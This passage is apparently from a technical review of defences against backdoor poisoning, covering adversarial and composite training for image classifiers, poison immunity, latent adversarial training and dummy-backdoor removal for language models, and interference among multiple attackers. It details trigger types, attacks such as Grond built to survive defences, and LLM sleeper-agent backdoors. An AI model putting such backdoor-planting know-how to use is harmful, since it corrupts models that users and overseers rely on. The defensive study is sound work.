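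The ranking reversed for the blended trigger. L∞ training at only 4/255 cut the ASR from 98.47 to 4.56 per cent with 87.17 per cent accuracy, while spatial training left it at around 80 per cent. The L∞ result is strong, given that this attack used ten times as many poisoned pictures as the patch attack. WaNet, which warps the picture, failed against L∞, spatial and perceptual training. In their 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues add a trigger of faint stripes, which L∞ training removed at 12/255 but spatial training did not.

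They conjecture that displacement easily distorts a small patch, which agrees with the half-pixel calculation above. But their patches were mostly checkerboards. A small displacement would change only the edges of a solid block of one colour, so the 3 per cent figure may not apply to it.

The recovery at 16/255 is harder to explain. A checkerboard keeps 87 per cent of its contrast after a change of that size, so the search has not erased it. The recovery is also unreliable. Gao and colleagues say that Weng and colleagues overlooked the effect of the budget, but the supplement to the earlier paper includes a CIFAR-10 run at 16/255, in which the ASR was 100 per cent and clean accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent. Weng and colleagues had poisoned ten times as many pictures and used a different network, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. A defender who raises the L∞ budget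 to stop a patch may therefore lose a quarter or more of the network's accuracy without weakening the attack.

Gao and colleagues found that spatial training with small displacements worked well against clean-label patches, but that dirty-label patches needed a budget of 0.075 in most cases, and even this failed when the attacker had poisoned 10 per cent of the data. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to control so much of a training set. That is reasonable for a large web scrape but less so for a small dataset with a few contributors.

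### Random changes are cheaper but weaker

Random changes of the same kind might be enough without the inner search, which takes most of the computation. Gao and colleagues trained on randomly displaced pictures against the patch trigger and on pictures with random noise against the blended trigger. The strength of the random change is set by σ.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
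| Patch, no defence | 94.82% | 100.00% |
| Patch, spatial adversarial training | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch, random displacement, σ = 0.1 | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Patch, random displacement, σ = 0.15 | 80.49% | 9.89% |
| Blended, no defence | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended, L∞ adversarial training | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended, random noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.92% | 56.86% |
| Blended, random noise, σ = 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

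At about the same accuracy, adversarial search defends far better than random displacement. But stronger random displacement cuts the patch's ASR to under 10 per cent, with a further four-point loss of accuracy and almost no extra computing. This makes it a real alternative, at least against a patch, for a defender who lacks the computing power for adversarial training. Displacement can also be too strong, because at σ = 0.2 accuracy fell to 63.92 per cent and the ASR rose slightly to 14.23 per cent.

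The search can also tolerate a little randomness. The journal version mixes the two kinds of change:

x′ = x + β · u + (1 − β) · v

where u is the adversarial change and v a random one. With β = 0.9, clean accuracy rose by one or two points and the ASR barely moved. By β = 0.6, most of the protection had gone.

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues filled a gap in the evidence on CutMix and mixup by testing both against dirty-label patches. They judged the results far from satisfactory. A defender who expects wrong labels as well as a patch therefore has more reason to use spatial training despite its drawbacks.

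### Combining displacement and recolouring

A defender doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch or a blended pattern. Gao and colleagues therefore propose composite adversarial training, which attacks each picture twice before the network trains on it:

1. Search for the displacement that most raises the loss, within the spatial budget, and apply it.
2. Starting from the displaced picture, search for the L∞ change that most raises the loss, and add it.
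3. Update the network on the result, with the label from the file.

(Anyone implementing this from the journal version should know that one printed formula adds the second change to the original picture, which would throw the displacement away. The accompanying text makes clear that the second search starts from the displaced one.)

The first version of the paper used budgets of 0.025 for displacement and 2/255 for the L∞ change. It tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks: three dirty-label patches, the four-corner attack of Turner and colleagues, two blended patterns and WaNet. The average ASR fell from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, and no attack exceeded 5.48 per cent. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent.

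Both L∞ training and displacement were necessary, since L∞ training alone did not stop the checkerboard and displacement alone did not stop the Hello Kitty pattern. Replacing the L∞ part with an L2 or a perceptual change made little difference. Combining L∞ with perceptual changes but without displacement failed on both patch attacks, so displacement is evidently the part that defends against patches.

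Accuracy falls more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so only 500 training pictures for each. Average ASR there fell from 97.85 to 5.46 per cent, but accuracy dropped from 75.89 to 56.18 per cent, and a random blended pattern still succeeded 22.88 per cent of the time. The journal version, which uses larger budgets, also reports that the method only partly removes a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has poisoned 5 or 10 per cent of the data.

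Neural attention distillation, the repair method from the earlier test of mixup and cutout, was the strongest alternative to composite training in the same comparison. It left an average ASR of 7.77 per cent on CIFAR-10 but kept 88.20 per cent accuracy. Unlike composite training, it needs some clean data. A defender with a few thousand trusted images should probably try it first.

### Attackers who know about the defence

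Gao and colleagues tried to break adversarial training with an adaptive attack. The attacker slightly alters 1 per cent of the training pictures, all from the target class, so that a network trained adversarially on them will misclassify pictures that contain a patch. To find these alterations, the attacker repeatedly trains a stand-in network with the same defence. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.79 per cent against adversarial training with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

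This result offers little reassurance, because the attack reached only 48.68 per cent even against a network with no defence, and only 1.66 per cent when the alterations were small. Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. They tested the attack against L∞ training but not against the composite method they recommend. An attacker who knows that the defender uses L∞ training at 8/255 also doesn't need such an elaborate attack, because an ordinary patch already works.

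*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) presents Grond, a more recent attack with a better record. Its trigger is a kind of adversarial example, a single faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels and pushes almost any picture towards the target class. The attacker adds this pattern to correctly labelled pictures of that class. The attacker also controls the training, and after every epoch finds the parts of the network that react most strongly to small changes and resets their weights to the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons.

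| Network | ASR before adversarial training | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.04% | 89.69% | 93.43% | 88.56% |
| VGG16 | 90.10% | 85.78% | 92.57% | 85.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.07% | 64.30% | 92.38% | 86.67% |

In Xu and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowers the attack success rate by 4 to 17 points, although they say it has no such effect. The backdoor remains quite usable in every case.

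The result is also odd because the ResNet-18 classified 62.24 per cent of pictures correctly under a projected-gradient attack after adversarial training, yet the trigger, a change of at most 8 levels, fools it on about 90 per cent of pictures. If the test allowed changes of 8 levels, it allowed the trigger, and accuracy under the worst permitted change could not have been above about 20 per cent. Either the test used a smaller limit, or the gradient search did not find the trigger. In the second case, a network can look robust in the standard test and still have a backdoor within the set of changes it trained on.

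Grond is more relevant to downloaded models than to poisoned data in the defender's own pipeline. An attacker who can only supply data cannot reset the model's weights, and without those resets two other defences could remove the backdoor. Xu and colleagues do not report adversarial training against this weaker version or test displacement.

### Defending against both kinds of attack

Many teams want protection from both adversarial examples and backdoors, and Weng and colleagues suggest adversarial training followed by neural cleansing. Neural cleansing reconstructs a likely trigger from the trained network, adds it to randomly labelled images, and fine-tunes the network on them until the trigger no longer predicts any label. On CIFAR-10 with a complicated watermark as the trigger, the attack success rate after cleansing was 39.3 per cent in a normally trained network and 1.2 per cent in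 an adversarially trained one. The trigger seems to be easier to reconstruct in a network that relies on bold features. But the first network had faced a dirty-label attack and the second a clean-label one, so the difference may not be due to adversarial training alone.

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, defend against both kinds of attack with one fine-tuning method. They found that a backdoored network assigns most untargeted adversarial examples to the backdoor's target class, while a clean network spreads them evenly over the classes. The backdoored network also represents these examples internally much as it represents images with the trigger.

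Niu and colleagues therefore make adversarial examples from a small extra dataset and fine-tune the network on them with their original labels. This resembles training on triggered pictures with correct labels, so it lowers label agreement without the defender needing to know the trigger. As the backdoor fades, the procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial training on the poisoned set lacks this benefit because the triggered pictures there keep the attacker's label. The extra dataset need not be perfectly clean, because the method alternates between repairing the network and using it to find poisoned pictures.

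Two papers from 2026 seek provable guarantees, which adversarial training can't give. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives guarantees that cover tampering with both the training data and the test input. One version trains separate models on separate parts of the data and adds random noise to the test input. The experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) let the defender specify separate limits on how many training examples the attacker corrupts, how far the attacker changes their features and labels, and how much the test input changes. Both approaches rely on random sampling and noise, without the inner search used in adversarial training. Their guarantees don't cover attacks that exceed the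 stated limits, and a bold patch may exceed them because it changes the test image a lot.

### Choosing the permitted set and paying for it

A defender who knows nothing about the trigger should train against both displacement and small L∞ changes. The budgets in the first version of the composite method, 0.025 for displacement and 2/255 for L∞, are a sensible start. If dirty-label patches are the main worry, the defender should raise the displacement budget. L∞ training alone at 8/255, the usual setting for adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, is a poor choice, and a team that already uses it should not count it as backdoor protection, because it may well be worse than normal training against a clean-label patch.

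Larger budgets are not reliably safer, even when nobody has poisoned the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looks for natural backdoors, which are patterns that happen to work like triggers in a clean network. In ImageNet networks trained with L2 limits, the attack success rate of one such pattern fell to 20 per cent at a budget of 1.0, but at 3.0 one search method found a pattern that worked 60 per cent of the time. A defender can also base the permitted changes on simulated triggers instead of general distortions.

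Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. Training with a ten-step search therefore takes about 11 times as much computation, and training with two ten-step searches takes about 21 times as much. The 50-epoch run in the running example has 78,125 updates, so composite training with two ten-step searches would need about 1.6 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

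The loss of accuracy is probably the greater obstacle. On CIFAR-10, composite training raised the error rate on clean pictures from 5.6 to 18.4 per cent. CutMix sacrifices almost no accuracy by comparison and does well against clean-label patches. Composite training makes most sense when the labels are suspect, the trigger could be of any kind, there is no clean data for repairing the model, and a successful backdoor would do more harm than the extra errors on clean pictures.

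## Adversarial training on simulated triggers

Composite training distorts every picture to try to damage the attacker's trigger. A defender can also imitate the attacker by planting simulated poisons or triggers during training without changing any labels. Geiping and colleagues call their version of this "poison immunity". They aim to expose the network to so much tampering during training that real tampering no longer affects it.

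### Poisoning each batch on purpose

Their main version imitates a targeted attack, in which the attacker solves

min over x_p of L(θ(x_p), x_t, y_t)

Here x_p stands for the altered training pictures, x_t for the attacker's chosen picture, y_t for its false label and θ(x_p) for the weights that result from training on x_p. The defender doesn't know which picture the attacker has chosen, so other training pictures serve as stand-ins. Each training step has four parts:

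1. Draw a batch and split it at random. Each picture goes into the poison group with probability s and otherwise into the target group. With s = 0.75, a batch of 128 puts about 96 pictures in the poison group and 32 in the target group.
2. Pick a false label for the target group. The defence uses the commonest label in the poison group, because the attack it imitates poisons pictures that already carry the label the attacker wants.
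3. Alter the poison group so that training on it would push the network towards the false label on the target group.
4. Put the two groups back together, with the labels from the file, and update the network.

For the third part, Geiping and colleagues borrow the method of Witches' Brew, the targeted attack that Borgnia and colleagues used to test augmentation. Let g_p be the gradient of the loss on the poison group with its own labels, and g_t the gradient on the target group with the false label. The defence changes the poison pictures slightly to reduce

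1 − (g_p · g_t)/(‖g_p‖ ‖g_t‖)

This is zero when the two gradients point the same way, so that training on the poison group also teaches the network the false label. The original attack takes 250 steps to prepare its pictures, while the defence takes five. Five can be enough because the defence works on the current network, whereas a real attacker has to prepare the poison on a stand-in. The update then trains the network on the altered pictures and on the target pictures with their true labels to counter the simulated attack.

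To imitate a patch backdoor, the defence puts the same made-up patch on pictures from different classes and keeps their labels.

### Results on small alterations

Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against several attacks that change many pixels slightly. All are targeted attacks except the hidden-trigger backdoor. Some assume the victim trains a network from scratch, and others assume the victim starts from a pretrained one. The table gives average success rates, mostly over 20 trials.

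| Attack | What the victim trains | No defence | Defence simulates the same attack | Defence simulates Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | Whole network, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network, from scratch | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, pretrained | 80% | 0% | 8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
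| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 56% | 25% | 3% |

Simulating Witches' Brew protected about as well as simulating the actual attack, and much better against the hidden-trigger attack. But every attack in the table makes the same kind of faint change as the simulated poison, so the results don't show that any simulation would work. The attackers adapted to the defence by preparing their poisons on a network trained with it, except for MetaPoison, whose poisoned pictures Geiping and colleagues downloaded ready-made.

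In the Witches' Brew test, clean accuracy fell from 92.0 to 88.3 per cent, and training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes. The protection depends heavily on s. When the victim retrained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 90 per cent of the time at s = 0.25, 70 per cent at 0.5 and 10 per cent at 0.75, while accuracy fell from 91.2 to 88.6 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut the same attack's success rate to 5 per cent, but accuracy was only 77.8 per cent.

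Two filters worked better than both methods in that test. They stopped the attack in every trial and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, although one of them required the number of poisoned pictures in advance.

### What changes inside the network

Geiping and colleagues plotted the network's internal features for the poisoned pictures and the attacker's target picture to see how the defence works. In an undefended network, the Bullseye Polytope poisons cluster around the target while keeping their own class, which causes the network to assign the target to that class too. In a defended network, the poisons no longer cluster there, and the network assigns those that do land near the target to the target's true class, despite their training labels. It treats them much like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

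The plots for patch backdoors are similar, and the defended network groups patched pictures with their true class. Plots of a few networks can suggest a mechanism but can't establish it.

Geiping and colleagues provide some firmer evidence that the protection lies in the features. They trained a network with the defence, then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without it. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when the defence stayed on throughout. A team that publishes a pretrained network can therefore pass on much of the protection to people who don't use the defence themselves.

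### Why correct labels can weaken an unseen trigger

Made-up patches, like the agent augmentation of Datta and colleagues, protect the network only if it generalises from them to the attacker's. Suppose the defender in the running example stamps random patches on 10,000 of the 50,000 pictures in each epoch, spread evenly over the ten classes, and leaves their labels unchanged.

If the network treats a fraction q of these patches as the same pattern as the attacker's, the label agreement that it learns from is

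(500 + 0.1 × 10,000q)/(500 + 10,000q)

The factor 0.1 is there because a tenth of the defender's patches land on trucks.

| Fraction treated as the same pattern, q | Lookalikes added | Of these, labelled "truck" | Effective label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 200 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 85% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The defender needs 625 lookalikes to bring effective agreement down to 50 per cent. That means stamping 3,125 pictures per epoch if q is 20 per cent, and 62,500 if q is 1 per cent. The second figure is larger than the whole training set, so stamping more pictures cannot make up for patches of the wrong kind.

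The defender has almost no chance of guessing the attacker's exact patch. A 4-by-4 patch has 48 colour values, and even if each can only be 0 or 255, there are about 280 trillion possible patches. The defence therefore works only if the network responds to the simulated patches much as it does to the real one, and the defender can't measure that without having the real trigger.

### Noise patches against a logo

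Geiping and colleagues tested this with two triggers, a square of random noise and a tiny Firefox logo. Each was a 4-by-4 patch on 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, all from the target class and correctly labelled. The figures for clean accuracy and training time are for the noise trigger.

| Simulated patches | ASR, noise trigger | ASR, logo trigger | Clean accuracy | Training time |
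|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 minutes |
| Noise, sides of 3 to 12 pixels | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 minutes |
| Noise, sides of 8 to 28 pixels | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% | 20 minutes |
| Patches optimised against the network | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 6 hours |
| Pieces of other pictures (CutMix) | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 minutes |

Training on small noise patches cut the attack success rate of the noise trigger by 40 points but that of the logo by only 14. The standard errors on the two logo figures are about 5 points each, so the size of the logo's drop is uncertain. The network evidently learned to ignore noisy squares rather than patches in general.

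Optimising the patches against the network took 20 times as long and hardly helped, possibly because the defence adjusted the patches' contents but not their shape or position.

CutMix did well against both triggers. Geiping and colleagues treat it as a case of their method in which the simulated patch comes from a real picture. The patch's resemblance to the trigger might explain CutMix's success against the logo, but pieces of CIFAR-10 pictures don't look like random noise. CutMix also changes the labels and sometimes covers the trigger, and either could explain the result.

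Adversarial training worked less well in all the patch tests than it did against faint alterations, and even the best patch result left an attack success rate (ASR) of about 25 per cent. Geiping and colleagues tested the defence against a single attacker, and Datta and colleagues adapted it for data from many contributors.

### Prompts as simulated triggers

The counterpart for a language model is to search for prompts that make the model behave badly and then train it to respond well to them. The prompt replaces the simulated trigger, and the good response replaces the correct label. R2D2, for example, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request, swaps tokens until a harmful answer becomes likely, and trains the model to refuse. This search takes a lot of compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024)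 puts the compute for R2D2 at about 6,600 times that of ordinary training on refusals.

R2D2 defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an honestly trained model to ignore its restrictions. Backdoors are a harder problem because the search has to find a trigger that the attacker chose arbitrarily. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied a model they had designed to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Training on the prompts they found could leave the hidden behaviour in place on the real trigger. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it could even strengthen the backdoor.

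Label agreement probably explains this. A search can find prompts that produce the bad behaviour without finding the trigger. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, training on them leaves it as reliable a predictor of the bad behaviour as before. The extra training also gives the model many examples of behaving well without the trigger, which may teach it to recognise the trigger more precisely.

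Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the case where the defender has a rough idea of the trigger. They took five models that another group had backdoored during training on human feedback. Each model answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword such as "SpyL4bb". The researchers then trained the models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), with and without approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed.

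The approximate triggers clearly improved the results for two of the five models but made almost no difference for the other three. Knowing roughly what a trigger looks like is evidently not always enough.

### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for words. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes a prompt. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Sheshadri and colleagues first look for a small change δ that makes the bad answer, ỹ, as likely as possible:

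min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

They then update the model to give the good answer, y, in spite of that change:

min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In the backdoor experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations of four layers, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Any trigger has to change the activations to change the answer, so a defender who trains against such changes may not need to know the trigger's wording. The defender does need to know roughly what the bad answers look like. Sheshadri and colleagues used a general collection of harmful text in place of the backdoored models' own answers.

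The table gives the average score from a reward model, a separate model that rates how safe an answer is. Higher scores mean safer answers. The last two columns are for the same models.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO on approximate triggers, with trigger | DPO with latent training, with trigger | DPO with latent training, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
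| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The fifth backdoor, with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", had a score of −12.7 after DPO and 2.4 after latent training that also used approximate triggers. Latent training lowered the score on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

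Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that latent adversarial training solves the problem that *Sleeper Agents* raised. Their results are impressive, but the trigger still made every model in the table less safe, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". They also tested keyword triggers in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, rather than the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They found the method hard to tune, and its results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size.

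### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, on models whose unknown backdoor made them comply with harmful requests. They first fine-tuned each model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contained the made-up word "BadMagic" and to refuse requests without the word. They then fine-tuned it to refuse 200 requests that contained "BadMagic".

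The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown trigger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It includes BEEAR, which perturbs activations to elicit harmful answers and trains the model to resist these perturbations, as latent adversarial training does.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals alone | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
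| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR succeeded on the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, whereas it was 5.4 with the dummy backdoor. The dummy-backdoor method also worked on two other 7-billion-parameter models and on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings for the rival methods, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

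These figures come from single runs on 99 test requests, and any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack. For triggers based on style, some of those successes may not be caused by a backdoor. In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues used biblical style as the dummy trigger, and Llama already answered 82 to 86 per cent of harmful requests in that style before they planted it.

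To explain why removal carries over, they measured how each trigger changes the activations, averaged over prompts:

Δ(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

Here h is the model's activation at a given layer. The changes that two triggers cause in h can be compared by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a word trigger and a style or structure trigger. By this measure, a Shakespearean phrasing and a nonsense word affect the model in similar ways, though a reader would see no resemblance between them. The simulated trigger therefore has to resemble the real one in its effect on the model, but it may not need to look like it.

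### When the unknown backdoor does something else

That similarity seems to come largely from the shared behaviour. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult, removing it barely affected an unknown backdoor that produced harmful answers. Both triggers were nonsense strings, so similar triggers alone were not enough to remove the unknown backdoor along with the dummy.

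Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) found that removing one backdoor can carry over to backdoors with different behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three rare words. Two changed the language, two changed the tone, two changed the use of capitals, and two made the model continue with a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time by adding its trigger to 1 per cent of ordinary training texts and leaving the rest of each text unchanged. The removal took 20 steps with batches of 1,024 texts, which included about 200 triggered examples in total.

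In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitals. The same amount of training on texts without triggers had no effect, which rules out simple forgetting. But removing the other kinds of backdoor had almost no effect on the two fixed-sentence backdoors.

Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the response of every part of the network to a given trigger. A removal carried over to that trigger when these changes were close to those from removing the trigger directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. This correlation doesn't prove that similar changes cause the transfer, because a model that has stopped switching to French will have different activations from one that still does, whatever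 made it stop.

The transfer extended to a backdoor added at a different time. In an 8-billion-parameter model with French and German backdoors from its original pretraining, removing either one removed the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their positive results may be partly due to the triggers, since all eight had the same three-word form and the models may have learned to ignore that form. Iwahana and colleagues provide stronger evidence on this point because their dummy trigger and the unknown trigger took quite different forms, but they tested a narrower range of behaviours. Neither study supports using one dummy backdoor against every possible attack.

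An attacker who expects this defence could try to build a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way. Bouger and colleagues warn that their measurements could help attackers do this, and Iwahana and colleagues did not test their method against such a backdoor.

### Choosing what to simulate

On images, CutMix is a better first choice than random noise patches because it worked on both kinds of patch and added no training time. The version based on Witches' Brew is worth its much longer training when the defender also fears targeted attacks or faint poisons.

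With a language model, the defender should start from the behaviour that would do the most harm. Latent adversarial training and dummy backdoors both need examples of that behaviour but not the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors to cover several behaviours, which would take more work and might make the model less useful. For text classifiers, *MBTSAD* (2025) describes a method that does not simulate a particular trigger. It retrains the model on text with its tokens split up, then uses the retrained model to teach the original, but it needs clean data equal to 20 per cent of the training set.

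A defender who already knows the trigger doesn't need to simulate it. They can add the real trigger to any prompt and train the model on the right answer, or edit the weights directly, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes.

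## What several attackers do to one another's backdoors

The defences so far assume a single attacker. A dataset with many contributors may contain triggers from several attackers who know nothing about one another, and their backdoors can interfere.

### Many attackers and one pool of data

Datta and colleagues introduced a setting in which a defender trains an image classifier on pooled data. The defender supplies part of the data, and N attackers supply the rest in equal shares. Each attacker creates a trigger from randomly coloured pixels, stamps it on some of the pictures they contribute, and gives those pictures a target label. The attackers do not cooperate, and each cares only about their own attack success rate (ASR).

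If the defender supplies a fraction V of the pool and each attacker poisons a fraction p of their own contribution, then

one attacker's poison share = (1 − V) × (1/N) × p

Datta and colleagues set V to 0.4 and p to 0.2. The table shows the formula's values for a pool of 50,000 pictures alongside the results they measured without a defence. ASR is averaged over the attackers.

| Attackers, N | Share per attacker | Poisoned pictures per attacker | ASR, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ASR, handwritten digits |
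|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6,000 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| 2 | 6% | 3,000 | 45.4% | 89.4% | 45.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1,200 | 22.3% | 88.6% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 600 | 12.7% | 79.2% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 60 | 9.3% | 74.5% | 5.1% |

They call this fall in each attacker's ASR the backfiring effect. The fall is much steeper at first, although they describe it as linear. For up to ten attackers, the CIFAR-10 figures are close to 92.5/N per cent, where N is the number of attackers. This formula gives 46.3, 18.5 and 9.3 per cent for two, five and ten attackers.

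The ASR therefore falls roughly in step with each attacker's share, as we would expect from dilution. But the pool does not grow when attackers join, so each attacker's poison count falls just as fast, while the number of competing triggers rises. The experiment cannot show which of these changes is responsible. A shortage of poison probably did not cause the early part of the fall, because each of two attackers still has 3,000 poisoned pictures, and Chen and colleagues needed about 50 in a much larger dataset.

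The drop in clean accuracy is also puzzling, since the attackers together poison 12 per cent of the pool however many there are. Datta and colleagues do not explain the drop.

### Comparing attackers with equal shares

In *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, Datta and Shadbolt found that a lone attacker had an attack success rate of 89.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, while 100 attackers averaged 12.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Results were similar on three other datasets, although 100 attackers averaged 27.5 per cent on handwritten digits.

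Datta and Shadbolt recognised that a lone attacker would normally have more of the pool to poison. They say in an appendix that they kept each attacker's share constant by basing it on the largest number of attackers in the experiment. If they did so here, every attacker poisoned 0.44 per cent of the data, or 264 of 60,000 pictures, whether alone or alongside 99 others. In that case, the ASR fell by 78 points while each attacker poisoned the same amount and the total rose from 0.44 to 44 per cent of the data.

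The heat maps in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) allow another comparison. Their rows give the poison rate, p, and their columns give the trigger density, which is the fraction of pixels that the trigger replaces. The results fit these labels, because at a density of 1.0 the trigger replaces the whole picture and the network identifies the true class about 10 per cent of the time, as expected by chance.

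The defender supplies a tenth of the data in this paper. By the formula, a lone attacker with a poison rate of 0.1 therefore poisons 9 per cent of the pool, as does each of ten attackers with a poison rate of 1.0.

| Trigger density | ASR, one attacker, p = 0.1 | Average ASR, ten attackers, p = 1.0 | Average ASR, ten attackers, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 13.5% | 22.2% |
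| 0.4 | 65.4% | 16.9% | 26.3% |
| 0.8 | 94.0% | 24.5% | 12.9% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At a density of 0.8, the lone attacker's ASR is 94.0 per cent, while the ten attackers average 24.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points. Dilution cannot explain this gap if each of the ten poisons the same share of the pool as the lone attacker. The comparison still has a weakness, because poison makes up 9 per cent of the pool with one attacker and 90 per cent with ten.

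These may also be the wrong cells to compare. If Datta and Shadbolt fixed the shares as they did in the earlier paper, attackers with the same poison rate have the same share, and the figures to compare at a density of 0.8 are 94.0 and 12.9 per cent. The lone attacker's poor results with sparse triggers suggest that they did. Nine per cent of the data is about 5,400 pictures, which would normally be plenty to plant even a sparse trigger, whereas in the earlier paper the same poison rates meant only 5 to 54 pictures per attacker.

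On either reading, the lone attacker does far better when the trigger covers 40 or 80 per cent of the picture. At 20 per cent coverage, the second reading gives 22.5 and 22.2 per cent, which shows no sign of interference. Attackers seem to interfere with one another most when all their triggers cover much of the picture.

The last row suggests why. For ten attackers, the standard deviation at a density of 1.0 is 31.6 points, as it would be if one attacker succeeded every time and the other nine never did. With 100 attackers, the figures imply that between 8 and 10 succeeded every time and the rest never did. At this density, every triggered picture is pure random noise, so the simplest explanation is that the network gave them all the same label, and the attackers who happened to choose that label succeeded.

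### When the network cannot tell triggers apart

If the network also confuses the attackers' triggers at lower densities, the ASR should depend on which labels the attackers choose. Suppose the network can tell that a picture contains some attacker's noise but not whose it is. If a fraction q_k of the attackers chose label k, and the network answers k with the same frequency, then

average ASR = Σ q_k²

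With labels spread evenly over K classes, this is 1/K. The experiments in Datta and Shadbolt's earlier paper provide a test of this formula, which is not their own. They had 100 attackers use triggers that covered 55 per cent of the picture, and varied how many attackers aimed for the same label.

| Target labels of the 100 attackers | ASR predicted by the formula | ASR observed | Standard deviation |
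|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from ten classes | 10% | 12.1% | 14.0 |
| 20 attackers for each of five classes | 20% | 20.4% | 15.8 |
| 40 for one class, 20 for each of three others | 28% | 30.8% | 24.8 |
| All the same class | 100% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The match is close. Each attacker in the last three rows poisoned 0.5 per cent of the data, so neither the count nor the share can explain the rise from 20 to nearly 100 per cent. The 100 patterns seem to act as a single trigger, "random noise". Its label agreement is low when the attackers want different labels and perfect when they all want the same one.

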